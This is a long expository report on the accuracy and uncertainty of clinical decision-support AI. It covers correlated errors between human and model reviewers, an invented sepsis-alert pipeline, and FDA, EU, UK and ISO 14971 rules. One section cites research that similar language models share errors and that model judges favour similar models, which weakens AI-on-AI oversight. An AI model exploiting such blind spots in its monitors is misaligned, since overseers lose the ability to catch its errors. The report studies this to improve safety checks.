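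A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who jointly recommend treatment for a patient with cancer. A surgeon, a pathologist and a radiologist have different knowledge, so their errors should overlap less than those of three radiologists. The advantage shrinks if they all work from the same summary. Du and colleagues found that language models often turn "possible" into a plain statement of fact when they summarise clinical documents. If the whole board receives such a summary, unanimous agreement does nothing to confirm that statement.

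How many cancers a panel misses also depends on its decision rule. Suppose three radiologists have the miss rates from the first example, 5% for easy cancers and 35% for hard ones, and don't influence one another. If one radiologist's suspicion is enough to recall the patient, the panel misses 2.2% of cancers. If recall requires a majority, the panel misses 14.5%, not much better than the 20% for one radiologist. A majority rule does prevent false alarms, which is also the main purpose of consensus meetings in breast screening. But a panel that sees only referred cases can't find a cancer that nobody suspected.

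Hospitals could also use software to predict which cases experts would disagree about, and reserve second opinions for those. The glaucoma pipeline by Wundram and colleagues produced a probability that tracked expert disagreement moderately well. In the two-reader example, the radiologists disagree on 9.5% of easy cancers and 45.5% of hard ones, so software that predicts disagreement would pick out the hard ones.

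Predicted disagreement between radiologists fails to identify the hardest cases. If 95% of radiologists would miss a certain cancer, two chosen at random will disagree about it 9.5% of the time, the same rate as for a cancer that 95% would catch. Low predicted disagreement can therefore mean that nearly all radiologists would be right or that nearly all would be wrong.

### A language model as the second checker

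A second language model can cheaply review every output of the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

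Models from the same company shared more errors, so choosing a checker from a different company may help. The benefit is limited, because the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges favoured the answers of models similar to themselves.

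These studies used general tests and older models, so their percentages may not apply to clinical work. The clinical evidence from 2026 is more encouraging but less direct. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, ratings from three other models helped physicians cope with flawed advice, but the researchers had inserted the flaws deliberately.

A hospital can measure how often two models make the same errors itself if it has cases with verified answers. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share ten. If they share 50, the second model can reveal at most half of the first model's errors. It also disagrees with the first model in 50 cases that the first model got right, so a clinician has to settle 100 disagreements to correct 50 errors.

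Like every other step in a chain, the checker needs the original notes and results. It should also give its own answer before it receives the first answer.

### The patients the invented pipeline still misses

Suppose the emergency department adds a second check for every patient who is not being treated for sepsis. The model misses 20% of septic patients, unaided clinicians miss 30% of those, and the new check misses 30% on average. A planner who assumes the errors are independent might multiply these rates and predict 500 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 missed patients.

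| Invented example | Septic patients missed | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from multiplying | 9 | 98.2% |
| Second check misses 30% of the remaining 90 | 27 | 94.6% |
| Second check misses 60% of the remaining 90 | 54 | 89.2% |

Part of the mistake occurs before the second check begins. Multiplying assumes that a patient gets treatment as soon as either the model or a clinician detects sepsis. But clinicians dismissed 40 correct alerts, and they missed 50 of the unflagged patients when using the software, instead of 30. The second check therefore has to find 90 patients instead of 30.

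The 90 septic patients whom the rest of the pipeline missed are likely to be harder to diagnose than most. A check that misses 30% of all 500 septic patients misses 150 of them. If 54 of those are among the 90, the check misses 60% of that group but only 96 of the other 410, or 23%. A hospital that tested the check on an ordinary sample of septic patients would measure the 30% miss rate, not the 60%. To measure the higher rate, it needs to test the check on patients whom the rest of the pipeline has missed.

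Of the 90 patients, 40 are among the 705 dismissed alerts and 50 are among about 8,600 unflagged visits. If the check misses 30% of them in each group, reviewing the dismissed alerts finds 28 patients, one for every 25 reviews, and reviewing the unflagged visits finds 35, one for every 246. A department with limited staff would sensibly start with the dismissed alerts, but if it stopped there, it would still miss 62 patients with sepsis, 50 of whom would have had no second check.

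## What regulators require when a clinician reviews the recommendation

Clinicians in the invented emergency department correct some of the model's errors and add others. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device regulation partly because a clinician can review its recommendations. EU law keeps such software under device regulation and also requires human oversight.

### The US exemption and its fourth criterion

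In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support functions out of the legal definition of a medical device. As the FDA explains, the exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
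2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The first three criteria concern what the software does and who uses it. A tool that reads X-rays or advises patients directly is a device, no matter how well its maker explains it. The fourth concerns how much the maker discloses and how much time the user has, and it determines whether a tool that meets the other three is a device.

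The FDA's guidance treats two similar tools differently because of the information they show about the underlying studies. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, includes one tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs and another that ranks treatments for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The chemotherapy tool identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient, and is exempt. The depression tool identifies neither, so it is a device. The examples don't indicate that the chemotherapy ranking is more accurate than the depression ranking.

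### What the 2026 guidance allows

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, disagrees that much has changed and notes that many existing policies remain. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Guidance of this kind is not binding, but developers can use it to judge when the agency is likely to act.

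The main relaxation concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA still reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. This policy, called enforcement discretion, protects developers less than the exemption does, because the agency can revise it without a change in the law.

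The new guidance extends the same policy to some risk scores, whereas the 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The table pairs examples from the guidance. In each pair, the FDA intends to enforce device requirements only for the software on the right.

| Device requirements not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
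| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

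The first three pairs differ mainly in urgency. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA classifies software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition and then raises an alert, and it names stroke and sepsis as examples. The invented sepsis model would therefore not be exempt, even if its display fully explained every alert.

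In its guidance, the FDA argues that automation bias, which includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, increases under time pressure. That is plausible, but the radiologists and dermatologists in the experiments described earlier made systematic errors with AI advice on past cases, where no patient was waiting. Having more time lets clinicians review a recommendation properly but doesn't ensure that they do.

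In one of the guidance's examples, software gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software has to estimate the alternatives' probabilities and apply a cut-off, but the guidance doesn't suggest a figure or call for evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. In the invented department, a 10% risk of sepsis is enough to justify antibiotics, so software that left out every diagnosis with a probability of 10% or less could hide a condition the doctor should treat.

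### What an exempt tool should disclose

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language the intended use, the required inputs and how the algorithm was built and tested. The description should let a clinician judge whether the data used to build and test the algorithm represent their patients, and it should identify groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. A developer may use another approach if it still enables independent review. Some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their approach does.

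The FDA also recommends that the output itself include "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one of its examples, a tool uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for people with chronic lung disease, and its output shows the clinician how many days of data are missing and whether the counts vary widely. Under this recommendation, if a US tool replaced a missing cholesterol ratio with an average, as QRISK does, its output would need to show the clinician the substitution.

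The guidance covers the part of case-level uncertainty that comes from defective inputs. It doesn't call for an interval around a patient's risk, a measure of how unusual the patient is, or an indication that the model's output is near its cut-off. On performance uncertainty, it calls for validation results but not for a statement of how precise they are. A developer could therefore report a sensitivity of 80% from 25 septic patients, and few clinicians would recognize how imprecise that estimate is.

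### Does the review filter out errors?

The argument for the exemption is that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can compare it with their own knowledge, so they will notice most errors before a patient is harmed. The statute requires only that the developer intend the software to let clinicians see that basis. It does not require the developer to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject.

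The clinician experiments described earlier give little support to the later steps. The autism tool showed the basis for its recommendations, as the fourth criterion requires, but in the few cases where it misled trainees, none of them noticed.

A diligent clinician can check one patient's inputs and reread the guideline behind a recommendation, but she can't check calibration that way. A surgeon would have needed outcomes from hundreds of patients to discover that ADNEX understated risks. A clinician also can't review a recommendation that the software fails to make.

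Defenders of the exemption reply that full device review would keep useful tools from patients. Exempt functions include drug-interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and lists of treatments from current guidelines. Hospitals use huge numbers of these, and guidelines change often. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) also argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics sells regulatory advice to such companies, but its point about small firms is reasonable. Some politicians thought the previous guidance already regulated too much. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* recounts that Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act.

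This reply is strongest where the tool is accurate, because clinicians make mistakes without software too. Suppose doctors working alone make 150 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, and then get an exempt tool that is wrong for 100. If they catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct recommendations, they make 40 + 45 = 85 wrong decisions. In another hospital, whose patients differ from those in the training data, the tool is wrong for 300. If the same doctors catch errors and overrule correct recommendations at the same rates there, they make 120 + 35 = 155 wrong decisions, slightly more than they would have made alone.

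So imperfect review doesn't make the exemption a mistake in every case, but it does mean that someone has to know how accurate the tool is locally, and the exemption doesn't assign that job to anyone. Congress provided one way to return an exempt function to device regulation. The government can issue a final order, after notice and comment, if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Evidence for such an order would be hard to gather, since the maker of exempt software has no duty under device law to report injuries to the FDA.

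### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

A sepsis alert that counts as a device gets more regulatory scrutiny. Most moderate-risk devices in the US reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA published in January 2025, recommends what these submissions, and those for riskier devices, should contain when the software uses AI. It has separate sections on risk assessment, data, validation and monitoring, with appendices on performance testing and usability. It was still a draft in October 2026, so it reflects the agency's thinking but not yet its settled advice, and even a final version would not be binding.

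Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The withdrawal made the draft more important. The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the 2017 guidance among the agency's existing policies.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and break the results down by subgroup. Subgroup results are hard to interpret without the intervals. The invented model's sensitivity of 80%, measured on 500 septic patients, has a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 83%. If only 25 of those patients belong to a minority group and the model flags 20 of them, the group's sensitivity is also 80%, but the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. Without the intervals, the model would appear to work as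 well for the minority group as for patients overall, when the study included too few minority patients to tell.

It also recommends repeatability studies, which test whether the device gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. A fixed model reading stored laboratory values passes trivially. The test is more demanding for an image tool that receives a new scan of the same patient, or for a language model that can answer the same question differently each time. Repeatability studies measure one source of uncertainty in an individual output, but they do not detect a mistake that the device makes on every run.

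Usability testing examines whether the intended users can operate the software and understand what it displays. For software that advises a clinician, the draft also recommends attention to how the clinician and the device perform together. This recommendation is the most relevant to a whole pipeline, because a study that tests only the model can't detect a loss of vigilance like the one in the invented department.

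These recommendations mainly concern performance uncertainty, which the draft covers much more thoroughly than the guidance on exempt tools does. A developer could follow them and still sell an alert that looks the same for a patient with an 88% risk as for one with a 16% risk. Precise averages and a test of clinicians working with the device would measure the harm caused by that display, but the developer would not have to show the uncertainty in each case.

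### Generative AI: two axes of risk

The draft assumes that developers can test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. That is harder with a chatbot, which accepts any question and can answer it in countless ways. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency concedes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

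It sorts software functions along two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: information that does not direct an action, information that does, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is therefore less risky than an equally supervised system that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

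The FDA intends to look at what the software does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive, and a conversation that starts as general information can turn into directions several messages later. The agency is also considering whether to treat measurements as riskier than their purely informational role suggests, because users often can't check them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this extends the idea behind the fourth criterion of the US exemption. This does not change the exemption itself.

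In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for devices. The comparison works well for severity but less well for probability, because the activity axis measures how much supervision an output gets, not how often it is wrong. A very accurate autonomous system could harm fewer patients than an inaccurate system whose supervisors accept most of its errors.

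### Examining a device like a doctor

The paper's central idea is a competency assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, the equivalent of written exams, and then go through what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. This could mean testing it on data from past patients, running it silently alongside real care, using trained actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases or running a prospective study, which not every device would need. The FDA would assess the finished product, not the general-purpose model inside it.

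According to the August article by Innolitics, one of the ten proposed benchmark elements covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another covers robustness, including whether repeated runs and reworded questions give consistent answers. A third considers automation bias as part of communication. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that members of an FDA advisory committee had earlier asked for submissions for generative AI devices to include uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model.

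This makes the discussion paper the only one of these US documents to directly address how a system behaves when its answer is uncertain. In that sense it covers case-level uncertainty, but it treats handling uncertainty as a skill to test before sale and doesn't require the clinician's screen to show an uncertainty figure. The test would also need several kinds of question, because models that were well calibrated on exam questions were much less well calibrated on ultrasound cases.

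The agency also asks what a device should be compared with, and suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, such as a delayed specialist review or no intervention. This would be the fairest comparison for a clinic with no specialist. A device meant as a second check needs to do more than match the median clinician, because a device that only does that may miss the same patients that clinicians miss.

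What regulators require may also depend on who makes the final decision. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA paper as considering "the combined performance of the clinician and device working together" where the intended use calls for it. The January 2025 draft includes the same idea, and combined performance would be the right measure for most decision support.

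Language models could help with the grading. The FDA expects expert adjudicators to be independent of the device's maker and of the company that built the underlying model, and would apply this expectation even when the adjudicator is a language model. This rules out an obvious conflict of interest, but the grader could make the same errors as the device, so a developer would still have to check it against human judgments.

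### Agents and models that change

Agentic systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. The FDA proposes an additional benchmark element for these systems, which would test whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool returns an error, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. These tests are sensible, and checking that systems notice tool errors would address one way that errors pass from one step to the next, but none of the three measures how uncertainty accumulates across steps. The FDA asks whether agentic systems need further oversight but proposes no separate rules for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that some agents may not be medical devices.

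A device built on another company's model can also change when that company updates the model, even if the device maker does nothing. The FDA therefore asks how device makers should detect such updates. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit a confidential file describing their models to the agency, and that device makers could refer to this file. Because submission would be voluntary, a developer with little to gain from disclosure may not file anything.

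Because premarket tests can't cover every input or later change, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This is performance uncertainty in a broad sense, since it concerns the product overall. Monitoring might consist of repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Patients treated in the first months would bear more of this uncertainty than those treated later.

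Innolitics strongly favours requiring less premarket testing in exchange for monitoring after approval. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, whereas monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz is more sceptical that this exchange will happen. She writes that the FDA has long had a policy of letting data collected after approval settle some remaining questions about a device, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. The exchange is also worth much less for a tool whose errors go unrecorded. Clinicians who review a sample of alerts will find false ones, but not the septic patients who never triggered an alert.

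### What the commenters wanted

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions, with competing views on how to regulate these devices.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants them to guide risk management and evidence without becoming a new classification system. It argues that the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device and should publish clear criteria with worked examples. Otherwise, it says, two companies could place similar products differently on the axes, or design a product around a category boundary instead of its real risks. The Chamber also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

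The Chamber's most useful objection is to the word "competency". A doctor who passes an exam on one set of cases probably has skills that carry over to others, but a model may not. The Chamber would prefer tests of each clinical task that identify where a system is reliable, where it is not and "what uncertainties remain". Such tests fit the evidence on calibration better than a general certificate would. The FDA's proposal is closer to this approach than the word "competency" suggests, because the benchmarks would depend on the device's intended use.

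*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for their devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the US exemption, which relies on clinicians to evaluate each recommendation. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

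None of this is likely to produce rules soon. Covington notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. Meanwhile, developers can use existing routes for narrow functions. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a clinician-supervised conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

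### The certification rules for health records

Other US rules apply to the electronic record systems in which much decision support runs. ONC, the federal health IT office, certifies these systems. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified products to give users information about the predictive models their developers supply. This requirement is tied to the record system's certification, so it covers models whether or not they are medical devices, including some that the Cures Act exempts.

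The rule lists 31 "source attributes", including the model's purpose and output, the patients it suits, uses to avoid, its input variables, how representative the training data were, and any external validation. Developers also have to describe how they measured validity and fairness and how often they check and update the model. A hospital would need roughly this information to judge whether the invented model was likely to suit its own patients.

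The rule requires measures of average performance but not confidence intervals, so it does not require performance uncertainty in the strict sense. It also does not require case-level uncertainty. The required information describes the model as a whole and is the same for every patient.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a deregulatory rule, HTI-5. A hospital that depends on the information would be wise to require it in its contract with the supplier.

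### European duties on oversight and accuracy

The EU has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. A doctor's ability to review the output may affect the risk assessment, but it doesn't exempt the software from the regulation.

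The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds on this classification. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most AI-based decision support is therefore subject to the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems. Three of the Act's articles directly affect what a clinician sees and does.

| Article | What the developer must do | Uncertainty required |
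|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Give users instructions that state accuracy, known limits and foreseeable conditions that affect performance, and help them interpret the output where applicable | Average performance, with no stated precision |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system | Neither kind |
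| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve suitable accuracy, keep it consistent over the system's life and declare the measures used | Average performance, with no stated precision |

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, particularly in systems that give recommendations to people. Under the US guidance, a clinician's review helps keep software out of device regulation, whereas the AI Act requires the developer to design for the possibility that the review will fail. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

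Making a physician aware of automation bias does not necessarily reduce it, as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests. The article doesn't require a developer to show that overseers catch a given share of errors. Article 13 could be read as requiring more, since it is hard to interpret an alert properly without knowing the risk behind it, but its text doesn't require an uncertainty estimate for each patient.

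The Medical Device Regulation supplies some of the missing detail. It requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and it requires makers of diagnostic and measuring devices to state the devices' limits of accuracy. This comes closer to requiring a statement of performance uncertainty than the AI Act does, although the stated limits need not be confidence intervals. Makers must also evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the device is sold.

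The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so developers do not need two separate approvals and can keep a single set of technical documents. In practice, it is hard to find notified bodies with expertise in both medicine and AI, and the technical standards that are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests have been slow to develop. That delay was a main reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

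The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier date applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. A developer whose sepsis tool also sets the order in which patients are seen should therefore not assume it has until August 2028.

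The AI Act's duties could be reduced before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law instead. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, regardless of any change to the AI Act's dates.

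### The UK

Great Britain still regulates medical software mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from an older EU directive. Much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class, so its maker can declare compliance without an independent assessment. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move many such products into higher classes. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. In September 2025, the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on rules for AI in health care.

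The 2002 regulations require makers of measuring devices to state the devices' limits of accuracy, which partly covers performance uncertainty. They impose no general duty to show case-level uncertainty. Software used in the English health service must also meet separate NHS clinical safety standards, which apply even to products that are not medical devices.

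## What risk-management, validation and safety-case standards require

Device laws require makers to control risk but leave most of the method to technical standards. The main one is ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in March 2025. It is voluntary, but regulators accept it as a way to meet their risk-management rules. The FDA also encourages developers of AI-enabled devices to use recognised standards like it.

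ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to ISO, the standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two companies with identical sepsis alerts could therefore both comply while accepting different numbers of missed cases.

### Harm as a chain of events

A wrong sepsis alert harms nobody while it is only on a screen. According to van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, the analysis starts with a hazard (a potential source of harm) and traces the events that could expose someone to it. That exposure is the hazardous situation, and it may or may not lead to harm. The probability of harm is then

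P = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm.

Suppose a pharmacist in the invented emergency department reviews every antibiotic order. The hazard is a false alert. The hazardous situation is that a patient without sepsis receives antibiotics, which happens if a doctor accepts the alert and the pharmacist doesn't stop the order. The harm is a serious side effect.

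| Invented example | Steps tested separately | Steps measured in the running pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags a patient without sepsis | 9.5% of visits | 9.5% of visits |
| Doctor accepts the false alert | 30% | 30% |
| Pharmacist fails to stop the order | 40% | 80% |
| P₁, needless antibiotics | 1.14% | 2.28% |
| P₂, serious side effect | 1% | 1% |
| P, harm per 10,000 visits | 1.1 | 2.3 |

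The pharmacist stops 60% of needless antibiotic courses in general. But the doctors have already dismissed the least convincing false alerts, so the remaining patients look unusually septic on the chart, and the pharmacist reads the same chart. If she stops only 20% of the needless orders for these patients, twice as many come to harm as the separate tests predict.

Multiplying is always valid if the maker measures each probability among the patients who reach that step:

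P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

It assumes independence only when the maker replaces the later terms with averages from other patients. The same applies to P₂. If patients with kidney disease trigger more false alerts and also tolerate antibiotics less well, the side-effect rate among wrongly treated patients will be higher than the general 1%.

A maker also has to trace every sequence of events that leads to the hazardous situation. In the invented department, the model, the clinicians and a weak second check together leave 54 septic patients untreated. The model never raised an alert for 30 of them, and a clinician dismissed the alert for the other 24, assuming the check misses 60% of the patients in each group. A risk file that listed only the model's misses would omit those 24 patients.

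Some practitioners reject the split into P₁ and P₂. O'Leary, in *Probability of Occurrence*, calls it a teaching device with no practical use and points out that the annex containing it sets no requirements. He expects the whole sequence of events to be rare, perhaps one occurrence in 10,000. This expectation suits a mechanical failure better than a false alert, which here leads to needless treatment in more than 1% of visits. Van Vroonhoven, who led the standard's working group, considers the split helpful but not mandatory.

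For frequent errors, a maker can run a pilot and count how many patients receive the wrong treatment, instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. This count already includes the effect of any dependence between the steps. A pilot is usually too small to measure rare, severe harms, so for those the maker has to multiply and needs the right probability for each step.

The general guidance from ISO (2020) has a section on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Undiscovered software bugs are a typical case. When assigning a safety class under IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, manufacturers must assume that a software failure will occur. A model's error rate is easier to measure, but the measurement applies only to patients like those it was tested on.

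### Why warnings rank last

If a risk is unacceptable, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider three kinds of control, in this order. The first is a design that prevents the hazardous situation, such as a single-use device that nobody can reuse. The second is a protective measure, such as a cover, a barrier or an alarm. The last is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training.

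A diagnostic tool with no dosing function is safe by design against dosing errors. Aletheia's filter, which blocks questions about drug doses, is a protective measure because it could miss some of them. An instruction in the manual for doctors to use their own judgment is information for safety.

Clinician review is harder to classify. Review that depends only on an instruction belongs in the last group. If the software blocks an order until a second person signs it, the block is a protective measure, although that person may sign without checking. Under the 2012 European edition, makers could not claim any reduction in risk from information given to users. The current edition has no such rule, but it requires makers to verify that each control works. A maker who relies on doctors to reject false alerts therefore needs to know how many they reject.

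The order of risk controls is a poor guide to how well each one works in decision support. Withholding uncertain predictions ranks above informing the user, but it also withholds correct predictions. In the simulation by Brown and colleagues, hiding predictions removed nearly all of the model's benefit at triage. The traffic-light ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues only gave users information, yet they improved physicians' reasoning. Makers should consider the higher-ranked controls first, but they still have to measure how each one affects patients.

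Individually acceptable risks can also add up to an unacceptable total, so the standard requires a separate evaluation of overall residual risk, the risk that remains after all the controls. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of a single control covering two independent risks, an arrangement that a manufacturer might judge unacceptable. Clinician review can easily become such a control. If the risk file lists the same doctor's review as the control for false alerts, missing data and unsuitable patients, one busy shift can weaken all three protections.

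The manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks, for example that the model misses one septic patient in five. Unlike an instruction, this disclosure doesn't tell the doctor what to do.

### What the guidance on machine learning adds

AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation and the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It leaves the risk-management process unchanged and adds no requirements (BSI, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence*, 2023). It focuses on risks that are greater in machine learning or unique to it, and warns that manufacturers may overlook hazards because they have little experience with similar products.

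The most relevant addition is overtrust, which means relying on software despite reasons to doubt it. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023) lists the causes given in the guide: too much confidence in the software, underestimating the risk, a heavy workload and a lack of confidence in one's own ability. Workload and self-confidence differ between hospitals and between users, so a manufacturer can't determine the risk of overtrust from one test of experienced doctors in a quiet room. The guide also suggests asking how strongly the output influences the user and whether the product can perform the same function without machine learning.

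A human who rarely needs to intervene may stop paying attention. RAPS gives the example of a partly self-driving car that might travel 100,000 km before an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to take over quickly. The comparison fits a doctor who has to notice the model's errors herself, but it fits less well when the software openly defers a case, because the deferral alerts her that the case needs her attention.

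In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, an international successor that builds on the AAMI guide and likewise adds no requirements to ISO 14971 (ISO, 2026). Its final draft recommends that the risk team include people who understand the clinical workflow and people trained in usability, who should consider how explanations affect the way users interpret the output. It also recommends that developers set acceptance criteria before they build the model, so that test results can't influence them.

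NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the companion document's 15-row table of hazards, which includes overtrust, and its scale of six levels of autonomy. But NSF finds that the document seldom explains how to measure the risks it names. For example, it mentions drift (gradual change in the data or in performance) and sample size but doesn't develop thresholds or calculations for them. A manufacturer could therefore list "overtrust" in the risk file, add user training as a control and never estimate how many wrong alerts users accept.

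The document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The abstract of an earlier draft from ISO (2025) did not mention this exclusion. NSF objects that language models are machine learning by the document's own definition and that the boundary is unclear for hybrid products. On a strict reading, the exclusion covers the whole San Diego sepsis system, even though only its second stage is a language model. ISO 14971 still applies to such a product if it is a medical device, but the manufacturer has less guidance.

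### What counts as foreseeable misuse

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The usability standard IEC 62366-1 provides methods for finding such misuse. It defines a use error as an action, or a lack of action, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Abnormal use is a conscious violation of normal use that no reasonable change to the user interface could prevent, such as sabotage or reckless use.

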